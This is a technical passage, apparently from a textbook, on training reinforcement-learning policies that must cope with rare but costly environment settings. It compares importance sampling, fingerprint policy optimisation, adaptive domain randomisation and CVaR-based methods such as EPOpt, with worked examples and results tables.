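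*OFFER* (off-environment reinforcement learning; Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) applies the idea to a policy that is still learning. It alternates between an importance-weighted policy-gradient step and an update to the parameters ψ of the sampling distribution. The second update is meant to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, measured as the sum of the variances of its components, and does not require the designer to specify which settings are dangerous.

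Rare episodes with huge penalties produce huge gradients, so a learning rate small enough for them may be far too small for other episodes. OFFER therefore divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the corresponding second derivative, which grows with the size of the rewards. Ciosek and Whiteson considered using Adam instead, but its updates are not linear in the gradient, so minimising the variance of the gradient would no longer minimise the variance of the update.

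One test of OFFER used the mountain car task, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In one episode in 100, the landscape shifts to the right and all penalties are 1,000 times larger. In one version, the policy had separate features for the two landscapes. In the other, it could not tell them apart, so the landscape was a hidden θ. In the first version, a standard policy-gradient learner improved in normal episodes but made negligible progress on the expected penalty, because normal episodes contributed almost nothing to it. Over 48 runs, OFFER did far better in both versions.

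When the landscape was hidden, OFFER came to sample the rare, shifted one about 90 per cent of the time. This is close to the 91 per cent that the formula for the best q gives if gradients scale with penalties, since the shifted landscape then has a relative weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the normal one 0.99. OFFER at first learned more slowly than the standard method in normal episodes, but it soon caught up because the hidden version used the same features for both landscapes, so experience in one carried over to the other.

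The convergence proof gives a limited guarantee because it assumes that J is well behaved in a region around a local optimum and that the learner never leaves this region. The proof holds for any q that covers every outcome, so in theory a poor q only slows learning. OFFER reduces noise in the estimated gradient of J but has no means of escaping a poor local optimum.

*Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same principle to actions instead of settings. It collects data with a separate behaviour policy chosen to lower the variance of return estimates. The learner knows the action probabilities of both policies, so it can compute the importance weights without a transition model. However, changing the actions cannot make a rare crosswind more frequent at the start of an episode.

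### Modelling the return across policies and settings

Alternating optimisation and quadrature (ALOQ) does not use gradients. In *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) fitted a statistical model of the return as a function of both the policy and θ, then used the model to decide what to simulate next.

The model is a *Gaussian process*. It predicts the value of a function at untried points from the values at nearby tried ones, and it attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, which is larger far from the data. *Bayesian optimisation* uses such a model to search for the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. An *acquisition function* scores each candidate point, and the search tries the highest-scoring one. A common choice is the upper confidence bound (UCB),

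μ + κσ,

where μ is the predicted value, σ its standard deviation and κ a constant. For example, with κ = 2, a candidate with a prediction of 480 and an uncertainty of 40 scores 560. It beats a candidate with a prediction of 500 and an uncertainty of 10, which scores 520. The rule favours points that look good and points about which the model knows little.

ALOQ first averages the model's predictions over p(θ), which requires no simulation, and picks the policy with the highest UCB for this average. It then picks the θ that would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average return. This second step is called Bayesian quadrature because it chooses points for estimating an integral. In each iteration, ALOQ also runs the simulator a second time to recheck the policy that currently looks best.

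In one test, a three-jointed robot arm had to reach a target without hitting a wall that was occasionally nearby. In another, some joint angles carried a 5 per cent risk of breaking a joint. ALOQ learned to avoid the danger in both. Paul and colleagues also ran REINFORCE and TRPO on these tasks for 2,000 updates with five episodes per batch. Both methods solved the tasks when the wall and the breakage were removed, but with these risks present they quickly settled on suboptimal policies and did not recover. A batch of five episodes misses a 5 per cent event 77 per cent of the time, so these results are further evidence for the failure seen in Cliff Walker and the two running robots, on tasks with a much simpler policy.

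In a variant of the arm task, joint friction was unknown, so p(θ) had to be estimated from runs of an earlier policy. The experiment compared three ways of using the estimate.

| Policy | Average cost | Share of episodes with a cost of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 19.82 | 0.2% |
| Best policy for the single most probable friction | 28.76 | 4.2% |
| ALOQ with θ drawn at random from the estimated distribution | 25.95 | 5.5% |

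The policy for the most probable friction had a cost below 20 slightly more often than ALOQ's policy (67.1 per cent of the time against 61.3), but it did worse on average because it broke the joint more often. Choosing θ actively mattered here, since the version with random θ was no better at avoiding the rare failures.

ALOQ also found a walking policy for a six-legged robot in which each of four legs could be intact, shortened or missing, giving 81 combinations. It searched only an existing archive of gaits. A policy learned for damage to the two rear legs also performed well on the physical robot.

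ALOQ is only practical for small problems. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of simulator runs, and a Gaussian process needs far more data as the number of policy parameters grows. On Cliff Walker, where the policy is a tiny network with 47 parameters, ALOQ's median return was only 57.2.

### Fingerprint policy optimisation

Fingerprint policy optimisation (FPO) leaves the policy to a policy-gradient method and uses Bayesian optimisation only to choose the sampling distribution. On HalfCheetah, for example, the search covers a single number, the probability ψ that the target speed is 4. Each iteration of the algorithm by Paul and colleagues has six steps:

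1. Choose ψ, the parameters of the sampling distribution q_ψ(θ).
2. Draw settings from q_ψ and run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
3. Update the policy with TRPO on this batch, without importance weights.
4. Estimate J for the new policy from fresh episodes.
5. Add the result to the data and refit a Gaussian process that predicts the next policy's J from ψ and a description of the current policy.
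6. Use the model to choose the next ψ.

The fourth step avoids random sampling of θ. If θ has finitely many values, the algorithm runs the policy in every setting and computes Σ_l p(θ_l) R(θ_l, φ). If θ is continuous, it uses adaptive Gauss–Kronrod quadrature, which evaluates the return at selected values of θ, combines the results with fixed weights and adds points where the estimate seems inaccurate. The estimate therefore weights a rare setting by its true probability.

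A Gaussian process can't take thousands of network parameters as input, so FPO describes the policy by a *fingerprint*. The *state fingerprint* is a normal distribution fitted to the states the policy visits, and the *action fingerprint* is one fitted to the actions it takes. The model also receives the training iteration number. That number alone was not enough, because the model then treated all variation in J as noise.

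Paul and colleagues stress on their conference slides that the fingerprints are meant only to tell policies apart, and neither describes a policy accurately. The model treats two past updates as similar only if they had similar values of ψ, iteration numbers and fingerprints. It compares fingerprints using the Hellinger distance, which is small when two distributions overlap a lot.

Paul and colleagues tested FPO with two acquisition rules, the UCB with κ = 2 and fast information-theoretic Bayesian optimisation (FITBO). FITBO picks the ψ whose result should reveal the most about the highest J that the next update could reach. It was designed for searches in which only the final answer counts. In FPO, every trial also changes the policy, so an informative trial can still make the policy worse. Paul and colleagues suspect that FITBO explored too much on HalfCheetah, where it did clearly worse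 than the UCB.

### Following a biased gradient, scored on the true objective

Because the update in FPO has no weights, it follows the gradient of the average return under q_ψ, which is a biased estimate of the gradient of J. The leaning drone shows why this can be an advantage. If a share ψ of the episodes has a crosswind, the unweighted gradient at lean φ is

20ψ − 2φ.

With the true crosswind share of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, a learner that starts at a lean of 0 moves to 0.1, and J rises from 90 to 90.19. If every training episode has a crosswind, the biased gradient is ten times as large and happens to point in the right direction, so the same step size moves the learner to a lean of 1, where J has its maximum of 91.

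At a lean of 1, the learner stays there only if it trains with ψ = 0.1. A learner that always trains with ψ = 0.5 ends at a lean of 5, which would be the best lean if half the episodes were windy, and its J is 75. The most useful ψ therefore depends on the current policy, and FPO has to learn this dependence from the J that followed earlier choices. Because those choices are scored on the true objective, the model can learn when oversampling has stopped helping.

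Unlike importance weighting, changing q also reshapes the surface that the learner climbs. In the two-peak example, a learner at x = 1 would move towards the higher peak if more than about 98 per cent of its episodes came from the rare setting, but J would fall until x reached about 2.28. FPO scores each ψ by the J of the next policy, so with an accurate model it would avoid these steps. Paul and colleagues suggest an objective that covers several updates as future work. For now, oversampling the rare setting early may be the better protection, because it can keep the policy from settling on the lower peak.

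### Final returns on the three tasks

The table gives the median return of the final policies, with the quartiles in brackets. The Random method trains like FPO, except that it draws a new ψ at each iteration without regard to the policy. EPOpt trains only on the worst-scoring part of each batch, or on the best-scoring part for HalfCheetah, where the rare event is a bonus.

| Method | Cliff Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
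|---|---|---|---|
| FPO, UCB, state fingerprint | 441.5 (427.1 to 450.0) | 5,464.0 (3,913.7 to 5,905.5) | 674.2 (490.6 to 713.3) |
| FPO, UCB, action fingerprint | 432.6 (335.2 to 440.4) | 5,231.8 (4,435.6 to 5,897.6) | 519.4 (408.1 to 629.7) |
| FPO, FITBO, state fingerprint | 443.6 (428.1 to 453.1) | 3,187.2 (2,973.9 to 3,923.7) | 704.2 (626.8 to 770.0) |
| Random | 358.9 (345.8 to 373.4) | 2,132.6 (1,722.3 to 2,645.5) | 575.6 (460.3 to 640.4) |
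| EPOpt | 282.1 (−44.4 to 354.4) | 4,066.0 (803.6 to 4,421.0) | −1,606.6 (−1,732.3 to −1,454.5) |
| OFFER | No score | 1,097.4 (1,093.9 to 1,111.2) | No score |
| ALOQ | 57.2 (33.5 to 77.2) | No score | No score |

EPOpt maximises a different objective from J, which partly explains its lower scores on J. It also draws its settings from p(θ), so it has few rare episodes to select. On HalfCheetah it needed about five times as many samples as FPO, and its lower quartile shows that some runs failed.

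OFFER's result on HalfCheetah is more surprising, since it finished less than 30 points above the naïve method. One possible reason is that a policy running at a speed of 2 is so far from the higher target that small changes barely increase its reward in the rare setting. The gradient there would then be small, and sampling the setting more often would do little to reduce the gradient variance, which OFFER minimises. This would fit the judgement of Paul and colleagues that OFFER converged to a local optimum, but they did not test the explanation.

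The FPO paper says OFFER could not be run on Ant because the weights would require the transition model. It gives a similar reason for not reweighting the training episodes to estimate J. However, FPO draws θ once per episode, so the ratio p(θ)/q_ψ(θ) should be enough. The paper's other objection to reusing the episodes is stronger, because FPO picks ψ to improve the policy, and a distribution that does this well may still give a noisy estimate of J.

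Their comparison therefore leaves out a simple baseline, TRPO with a fixed amount of oversampling and importance weights. The closest method they include is Enum, which keeps the probability weights. Random did better than Enum on Ant and worse on HalfCheetah, so these experiments do not settle whether keeping or dropping the weights is better.

### How much does choosing ψ add?

Paul and colleagues attribute FPO's success to its active choice of ψ. We can check this against the Random method, which oversamples rare events but does not adapt to the policy. Random closes 96 per cent of the gap between the naïve method and FPO on Ant, 86 per cent on Cliff Walker and only 24 per cent on HalfCheetah.

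On Ant, then, oversampling accounts for most of the improvement. The quartile ranges of Random and FPO overlap heavily, and the robots ended up running at almost the same speeds. The researchers also trained five learners with the probability of damage fixed at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. All five eventually performed about as well as FPO, though they learned much more slowly at first. FPO kept ψ near 0.5.

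The exact value of ψ hardly matters in this task because the best policy stays roughly the same across a wide range of values. If running fast is not worth a 5 per cent risk of damage, it isn't worth a 50 per cent risk either. Oversampling therefore lets the learner encounter damage more often without changing how it should respond.

HalfCheetah is different because the best compromise between target speeds of 2 and 4 depends on how often each target occurs. FPO has a large advantage over Random there, even though its schedule was fairly simple. Its ψ began at about 0.5 and stayed around 0.6 once the robot could run faster than 2. Random's ψ averages 0.5 but jumps between values close to 0 and close to 1, so successive updates may undo each other. These jumps, rather than a failure to adapt to the policy, could explain Random's poor result. A run with ψ fixed at 0.6 would distinguish the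 two explanations, but Paul and colleagues report fixed values only for Ant.

On Cliff Walker, FPO chose distributions that put the cliff nearer than the true distribution does, as expected given the large penalty for falling. Random's median was about 83 points lower than FPO's, and their quartile ranges do not overlap, so the choice of ψ probably matters for the final policy on that task.

### The cost of estimating J

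FPO runs extra episodes after every update to estimate J, while Random and a fixed ψ do not. The paper's text does not state whether the comparison counts these episodes. If a HalfCheetah batch holds 12 episodes and the estimate uses five from each of the two settings, the extra episodes would increase FPO's simulation per update by 83 per cent.

This matters little for final returns where the competing method had stopped improving, as the naïve method seems to have done on HalfCheetah. It matters more for the claim that FPO learns faster than a fixed ψ on Ant, because an early lead measured per update could shrink or disappear when measured per episode. The extra episodes also cover every setting under the current policy, so a learner could train on them instead, much as Enum does.

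The same step limits how many dimensions θ can have. With two dimensions, a rule with 15 points per dimension needs 225 evaluations. Many applications of domain randomisation have far more dimensions. With only two values for each of the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomised, the sum for J would have about 4 × 10²⁸ terms. Random sampling would avoid the sum, but the estimate of J would miss rare settings, just as the naïve gradient does.

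FPO also assumes that p(θ) is known. The example of the arm with unknown friction suggests that an estimate from earlier trials can be good enough, but the designer would have to use judgement to assign a probability to any event too rare to appear in those trials. If p(θ) gives such an event zero probability, FPO's estimate of J will exclude it, however often q_ψ includes it in training.

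## Adapting the randomisation range during training

In many domain randomisation projects, p(θ) is unknown and there are too many hidden parameters for fingerprint policy optimisation. An engineer who doesn't know a robot's friction usually picks a lower and an upper limit, and the simulator draws values uniformly between them. If the range is too narrow, the real robot's friction may fall outside it, and if it is too wide, training becomes harder. Several methods therefore change the range during training, depending on how well the current policy performs.

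### What uniform randomisation gains and costs

Even a narrow range can help a lot. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained two policies to balance an inverted pendulum on a simulated quadrotor. One trained with fixed parameters. For the other, the simulator scaled the mass, inertia and motor response times by separate random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. The table gives the mean reward and its standard deviation.

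| Training | Reward during training | Reward in 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 427.98 ± 138.62 | 439.89 ± 175.97 |
| Randomised parameters | 398.45 ± 130.33 | 642.97 ± 232.07 |

Randomisation raised the test reward by 46 per cent and lowered the training reward by 7 per cent. Haridevan and colleagues describe the randomised policy's learning as more conservative. But the two policies trained in different conditions, so the lower training reward may partly reflect a harder task. A test on the unmodified quadrotor would show whether the randomised policy performs worse there, but the paper doesn't report one.

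A range five times as wide produced a much less favourable result. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) studied a car's powertrain, which vibrates when the driving force changes suddenly. Their simulator varied two masses, three damping coefficients and the play between the gears by up to 50 per cent either way. They compared a learned policy, a conventional controller designed for the nominal values, and a combination in which the policy adds a correction to the controller's output. The table gives the mean tracking error (lower is better).

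| Controller | Nominal values, no gear play | 100 random parameter sets | 256 extreme combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 0.979 | 0.950 | 1.478 |
| Conventional controller alone | 0.589 | 0.646 | 1.670 |
| Both together | 0.796 | 0.700 | 1.091 |

The learned policy did worse on average than a controller designed without regard to the variation, and better only at the extremes. On a physical test bench with gear play of 5 mm, the errors were 0.400 for the policy, 0.263 for the conventional controller and 0.234 for the two combined. Yonezawa and colleagues suggest that the policy did poorly because their randomisation range was too large. They did not train on a narrower range, though, so the small network (64 neurons per layer) or the short training (500 episodes) could also be responsible.

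Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives a common explanation for such results. A policy trained on widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe across the whole range, which makes it less precise on any one robot.

If θ is hidden, this caution can be optimal for the averaged objective. Suppose the best action shifts in proportion to a parameter, and the return falls with the squared distance from the best action. When the parameter varies uniformly by up to w either way, the best fixed action has an average loss proportional to w², which is a shortfall of kind (c). Widening the range from ±10 to ±50 per cent therefore multiplies this loss by 25.

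Wide ranges can also make the optimisation itself fail. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, randomised only the background colour of two simple games. The right action never depends on the colour, so in each game a single policy can be optimal for every colour.

In the first game, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a value-based learner learned more slowly when the background varied across an eighth of all colours. When the background varied across half of all colours, the learner also reached a lower score. In the second, a car-racing game, a PPO learner trained on the full range of colours failed to learn.

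Slaoui and colleagues obtained good results on both games by training on one background and adding a penalty whenever a change of colour altered the network's internal features. A single policy could therefore do well on every colour, but the randomised learner did not find it, which is a shortfall of kind (a). However, the agent could see the colour, so the experiment concerns the harm from training on varied environments more than the harm from a hidden variable.

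In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) gave the policy the simulator's parameters as an input. A PPO learner trained uniformly over a wide grid of settings still scored below learners trained on each setting separately. Hidden information therefore cannot explain the gap. Part of the grid was physically impossible, and the learner may have learned little from episodes there.

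### Active domain randomisation

Some settings may be more useful for training than others. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues demonstrated this in *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), using a game in which a spacecraft has to land softly in a marked zone. They varied the strength of its main engine between 8 and 20, with a default of 13. Weaker engines make the task harder, and below about 7.5 a soft landing is impossible.

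An agent trained on engine strengths sampled uniformly from the whole range failed with weak engines, while one trained only on strengths between 8 and 11 did well across the range, including at strengths it had not trained on. Uniform sampling draws only a quarter of its episodes from that band.

The designer usually doesn't know which settings are hard, particularly when many parameters vary together. Active domain randomisation searches for them with a group of small sampling policies called *particles*. Each round of training has five steps:

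1. Each particle proposes a setting by making a small change to its previous one.
2. The simulator runs the agent's policy in each proposed setting and also in a reference setting, normally the simulator's default.
3. A *discriminator*, a network trained to tell the two kinds of episode apart, scores each episode from a proposed setting.
4. The agent trains on the episodes from the proposed settings, using the task's ordinary reward.
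5. The particles and the discriminator are updated.

A particle's reward for a proposed setting is

r = log D(randomised | τ),

where D is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct answer, that episode τ came from a randomised setting. The reward is high when the policy behaves differently from the way it does in the reference setting. As the agent learns to cope with a setting, its behaviour there should become harder to distinguish, and the reward should fall.

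If all the particles gathered in one place, the agent would see little variety. The method therefore updates them with Stein variational policy gradient. For particle i with parameters ψ_i, the update is

ψ_i ← ψ_i + (η/N) Σ_j [ k(ψ_j, ψ_i) ∇J_D(ψ_j) + α ∇_{ψ_j} k(ψ_j, ψ_i) ],

where J_D is a particle's expected reward, N the number of particles, η the step size and k a measure of similarity. The first term moves each particle towards higher reward, using the gradients of similar particles as well as its own. The second pushes similar particles apart, and α sets how strongly. Mehta and colleagues used ten particles for the lander and 15 for the other tasks.

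In the landing game, the particles sampled engine strengths almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps. They then sampled strong engines more often until about 800,000 steps, by which time the agent could handle them, and then shifted to weak ones. With weak engines, the final policy landed far better than the uniformly trained policy did.

Active sampling also did better on two simulated robot arms. One arm had to push a puck whose friction and damping varied. Both methods trained in a range where only a quarter of the settings let the puck slide, and the tests used more slippery settings outside that range. Active sampling did better in all but one test region. The other arm had to touch a target while eight joint parameters varied, and active sampling did better on a held-out setting with very weak motors.

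Mehta and colleagues then transferred five policies per method to physical arms and tested each on 25 targets in every condition. The actively trained policies performed as well or better, and their results varied less.

They attribute the policies' high variance to uniform sampling. They argue that a random mix of easy and hard settings makes the agent repeatedly learn and unlearn useful behaviour. On the puck task, the agent trained this way did lose skills it had acquired early in training.

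This fits the earlier analysis of disagreement between settings, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. They measured the spread of final performance over five training runs, not the variance of the gradient. The learner was also an off-policy actor-critic method that reuses old episodes, so its errors may differ from those of TRPO or PPO.

The discriminator detects differences in behaviour, whether or not the agent can improve. When Mehta and colleagues first allowed engine strengths from 6 to 20, the particles concentrated on engines too weak to land with, and the agent learned useless policies. The discriminator can always easily tell a lander that falls whatever it does from one that flies normally, so it keeps rewarding the particles for proposing weak engines. Raising the lower limit to 8 solved the problem. Mehta and colleagues present the lopsided sampling as a useful warning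 that the range is unsuitable, but it is useful only if someone inspects it.

### Widening the range as the policy succeeds

Another approach, *automatic domain randomisation*, starts training in a single easy setting and widens the randomisation range only when the policy performs well enough. OpenAI used it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The simulator draws each parameter's value uniformly between that parameter's own lower and upper limits.

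In some episodes, the simulator fixes one parameter at one of its limits, draws the others as usual, and records the policy's performance for that limit. Once it has enough records, it compares their average with two thresholds. If the average is above the higher threshold, the limit moves outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below the lower one, the limit moves inwards by the same step. The range therefore widens quickly for parameters that cause the policy no difficulty and stays narrow for those that do.

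OpenAI trained the policy with PPO and gave it a memory. A conventional algorithm chose the moves for solving the cube, and the policy carried them out with a physical robot hand. The policy completed the hardest scrambles in 20 per cent of trials.

Running episodes at the limits can also expose failures that could go unnoticed under uniform sampling, which rarely produces values close to a limit. However, the rule tests one limit at a time, so two parameters will rarely be extreme in the same episode. That combination can cause a failure even when each parameter is harmless at its own limit.

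DORAEMON (domain randomisation via entropy maximisation), which Gabriele Tiboni and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the separate limits with one optimisation problem. After each round of training, it chooses a new distribution q that maximises the entropy H(q), a measure of how spread out q is, subject to two constraints:

- P_{θ∼q}(success) ≥ α
- KL(q‖q_old) ≤ ε

The first constraint keeps the policy's success rate above a chosen level α. The second limits how far the new distribution q can move from the previous one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. DORAEMON estimates the success rate for a candidate q by reweighting episodes it has already run, so it needs no extra simulation. If the success rate falls below α, DORAEMON first searches for a distribution that brings it back up to that level. The method also worked on a real robot arm, which pushed a box without further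 training.

The constraint applies to the average success rate, so it protects poorly against rare but significant events. A setting with a probability of 2 per cent can lower the success rate by at most two percentage points, even if the policy always fails there. A failure also counts the same whether it reduces the return by 5 points or 5,000. DORAEMON can therefore widen the range while J under p(θ) gets worse.

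### Sampling by return or by regret

Mozifian and colleagues moved the distribution in almost the opposite direction from active domain randomisation, towards settings where the policy already does well. They started from a deliberately wide distribution p and learned a narrower q by maximising

E_{θ∼p}[ R̃(θ) log q(θ) ] − α KL(p‖q).

R̃ is the policy's return in each setting, rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. The second term keeps q close to p. If q can take any shape and no rescaled return is below −α, setting the derivative to zero gives

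q(θ) = p(θ) (1 + R̃(θ)/α).

With α = 1, a setting with an average return keeps its original probability. A setting's probability doubles if its return is one standard deviation above average and falls to zero if its return is one standard deviation below. This removes impossible settings, but it would also remove hard ones that the policy has not yet learned.

For a simulated one-legged hopper, the search began with torso sizes from −0.1 to 0.2 and ended with sizes from about 0 to 0.09. Seven repetitions gave almost the same limits, which closely matched the sizes at which a policy trained from scratch could succeed. The learned range for the hopper's friction, however, ran from −3 to 3. Negative friction is physically meaningless, so a high return does not show that a setting is realistic.

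Choosing settings with high *regret* is one way to avoid both impossible and trivial ones. Regret is the gap between the best return any policy could achieve in a setting and the current policy's return. It is about zero in settings the policy has mastered and in impossible settings, where no policy could do better.

The best achievable return is normally unknown, so PAIRED (Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trains a second agent and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. A third network designs environments to maximise this difference. If all three reached equilibrium, the first agent would have the smallest possible worst-case regret.

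*Prioritized Level Replay*, by Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel (2021), keeps a list of environments and returns more often to those where the value function's predictions have been least accurate, on the assumption that the agent still has something to learn there. It does not use a second agent.

That assumption can fail when θ is hidden. A value function that does not receive θ cannot be accurate in both calm air and a crosswind, so its error in at least one of them stays large even after the policy has stopped improving. In the leaning drone example, the method would keep replaying windy episodes, where the error is largest. Giving the value function θ as an input should prevent this.

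### How a new range can change the best policy

All these methods change how often the learner trains in each setting. If the policy receives θ, this does not change the best policy, because the policy can respond to each setting separately. If θ is hidden, the best policy can change with the mix of settings, as the best lean did in the drone example.

The change can also be abrupt. Suppose a drone can fly straight to a gate or take a sheltered detour. The direct route scores 100 in calm air and 0 in a crosswind, while the detour always scores 80. A crosswind occurs in 10 per cent of real flights.

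| Share of crosswind episodes | Average for direct route | Average for detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (real flights) | 90 | 80 | Direct |
| 50% (adapted training) | 50 | 80 | Detour |

A learner that optimises perfectly on the equal mix will choose the detour and lose an average of 10 points per flight in real conditions. The detour becomes the better choice once more than a fifth of the episodes have a crosswind. More training on the equal mix would only strengthen the learner's preference for the wrong route.

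Methods based on regret favour this change. Flying direct has a regret of 80 in the crosswind, and the detour has a regret of 20 in calm air, so the detour minimises the worst regret if the learner has to pick one route. Choosing the detour lowers J, but it may suit a designer who cares about bad settings, a different aim that the next section covers.

The results on HalfCheetah and Ant showed that whether the mix of training environments matters depends on the task. In the landing game, an agent that can land with a weak engine can usually also land with a strong one, so concentrating training on weak engines did little harm.

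Importance weights correct the average directly but can be noisy. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), Minqi Jiang and colleagues proposed another correction, called SAMPLR. It lets an adaptive method choose the episodes but evaluates each action under the true distribution. At each step, it

- takes the history h of what the policy has observed and done so far;
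- draws a setting θ′ from p(θ′ | h), the probability of each setting given that history under the true p(θ);
- simulates one step of the policy's chosen action in θ′, from a state consistent with h;
- uses the resulting reward and next state in the policy update, then continues the episode in its original setting.

Suppose the drone in the example drifts before choosing a route in 70 per cent of crosswind episodes and 10 per cent of calm ones. The drift gives it a hint about whether there is a crosswind.

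| Hint | Crosswind probability in real flights | Direct route's value in real flights | Crosswind probability in equal mix | Direct route's value in equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 44% | 56 | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| No drift | 3.6% | 96 | 25% | 75 |

The detour is worth 80 in every case. In real flights, the drone should therefore take the detour after a drift and fly direct otherwise, which gives a J of 93.8. A learner trained on the equal mix without correction always takes the detour and gets 80. When an episode has no drift, SAMPLR evaluates it with a crosswind only 3.6 per cent of the time, so the direct route appears to be worth 96 and the learner chooses it.

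Jiang and colleagues proved that SAMPLR's correction preserves optimality under the true distribution. They tested it on a navigation task with two kinds of fruit and a car-racing game with invisible ice. In both, SAMPLR led to better policies under that distribution than uncorrected replay did.

SAMPLR requires a known p(θ), a way to calculate or sample from p(θ′ | h), and a simulator that can start from any state. It also does not correct how often the learner encounters each history. This is harmless if the policy can respond to every history separately. But a policy with little memory has to use one response for several histories, and how often each one occurs still affects which response is best.

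Adapting the range also has limited effect when the policy receives no information about θ before it acts. In that case p(θ′ | h) equals p(θ′), so SAMPLR draws crosswinds in 10 per cent of cases, however often the training method selects them. This restores the right objective, but crosswinds are again as rare in the updates as they were at the start. In a problem with a single decision, adapting the range would then achieve nothing.

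### Staged training and well-chosen fixed ranges

If a system has several uncertainties, a designer can introduce them one at a time. In *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) did this for a simulated powertrain like the one described above. Training had five stages of 100 episodes. The first stage used nominal values, the second added variation in the masses and the target motion, and the third added variation in the damping. The last two stages introduced gear play, first with a fixed width and then with a random one.

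A network trained in stages can forget what it learned earlier. The method counters this by mixing in systems from earlier stages and by adding a penalty to the policy's loss,

(λ/2) Σ_j F_j (φ_j − φ_j*)²,

where φ* holds the parameters at the end of the previous stage. F_j estimates how strongly parameter j affected the policy's actions in earlier stages, so the parameters that mattered most then change least.

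The table gives the tracking error over 100 randomly varied powertrains.

| Controller | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Staged training, with conventional controller | 0.6402 | 0.2201 |
| Everything randomised from the start, with conventional controller | 0.7364 | 0.3039 |
| Staged training, without conventional controller | 0.8085 | 0.3052 |
| Conventional controller alone | 0.7153 | 0.7379 |

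Staging reduced the mean error by 13 per cent compared with randomising everything at once. It also helped under nominal conditions, where the error was 0.717 with staging and 0.881 without, although the conventional controller alone did better, at 0.589. Without the conventional controller, staged training did worse than every other method in the table.

The gap of 0.096 between the first two methods is about two and a half times the standard error from testing on 100 powertrains. But the standard deviations describe variation between powertrains, not between training runs, so the gap could come from a lucky run. In the other powertrain study, five runs of the combined method had a standard deviation of 0.146 under nominal conditions, though the comparison is rough because that study used a related algorithm and a smaller network. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the stages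 from that of the penalty against forgetting, since the fully randomised learner had neither.

Both learners in this comparison ended with the same wide range, so it does not show whether staging beats a carefully chosen, narrower fixed range. In the landing game, one of the few tests of that kind, active domain randomisation approached but did not exceed the performance of training on a fixed range of engine strengths from 8 to 11. On Ant, the policies that Paul and colleagues trained at fixed damage rates also eventually matched their adaptive method, though they learned more slowly.

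In both tasks, someone knew in advance which settings to emphasise. The choice was not obvious for the arm with eight varying joint parameters, and Mehta and colleagues compared their method there only with uniform sampling.

A designer can sometimes get this knowledge by measurement. Lee recommends first identifying the important dynamics of the real robot, then randomising only the remaining uncertainty, using plausible combinations of parameters. When the randomisation range widens in stages, Lee also advises checking that the final distribution covers the intended conditions and that training still includes some easier cases.

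## Optimising for bad settings instead of the average

Even with well-chosen training settings, a learner that finds the exact optimum of J can learn a policy that fails badly in some of them. Suppose policy X returns 100 in 98 per cent of cases and −1,000 in the other 2 per cent, while policy Y always returns 75. X averages 78, so it has the higher J.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction ε of cases, can reverse this ranking. With ε = 0.05, the worst cases for X are the 2 per cent that return −1,000 and another 3 per cent that return 100:

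(0.02 × (−1,000) + 0.03 × 100) / 0.05 = −340.

Y's CVaR is 75. CVaR in fact prefers Y for any ε below 0.88.

A learner that returns X has made no optimisation error. X's shortfall is of kind (b), poor performance in a particular setting, so a designer who wants Y must change the objective. One way is to keep the average and increase the penalty for failure, since Y has a higher J than X once a failure returns less than −1,150. But the designer then has to assign a precise value to a failure, whereas CVaR only requires deciding how much of the tail matters.

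An equivalent definition of CVaR shows how it changes the weights of the settings:

CVaR_ε(φ) = min_q Σ_θ q(θ) R(θ, φ), with q(θ) ≤ p(θ)/ε for every θ.

Here an imaginary opponent picks the distribution q but can't make any setting more than 1/ε times as likely as it is under p. For policy X, the opponent raises the probability of failure from 0.02 to 0.4, which again gives −340. In the leaning drone example, the opponent can raise the share of crosswind episodes from 0.1 to 0.1/ε. The best lean is therefore 1 degree at ε = 1, 2 degrees at ε = 0.5 and 5 degrees at ε = 0.2. It stays at 5 degrees for smaller ε, because leaning further would make the return lower in calm air than in the crosswind.

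### Training on the worst episodes

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned this objective into a simple training procedure. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw N settings from p(θ).
2. Run one episode in each setting with the current policy.
3. Find the return Q that separates the worst fraction ε of the episodes from the rest.
4. Discard every episode with a return above Q.
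5. Make one policy-gradient update, using TRPO, on the episodes that remain.

The procedure approximates the gradient of CVaR, which for single episodes is

∇CVaR_ε = (1/ε) E[ 1{G ≤ q} (G − q) S ],

where G is the return, S the score and q the return at the ε-quantile. The indicator 1{G ≤ q} is 1 for the worst episodes and 0 for all others. Since G − q is never positive for an episode in the tail, the update makes the actions of the worst episodes less likely.

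In this formula, q acts as a baseline, but it affects the expected gradient as well as the noise. An ordinary baseline adds no bias because scores average to zero over all episodes. They generally do not average to zero over the worst episodes, since an episode's actions help determine whether it is in the tail. Rajeswaran and colleagues used a linear value function fitted to the remaining episodes instead of q. Performance fell very quickly when they removed this baseline.

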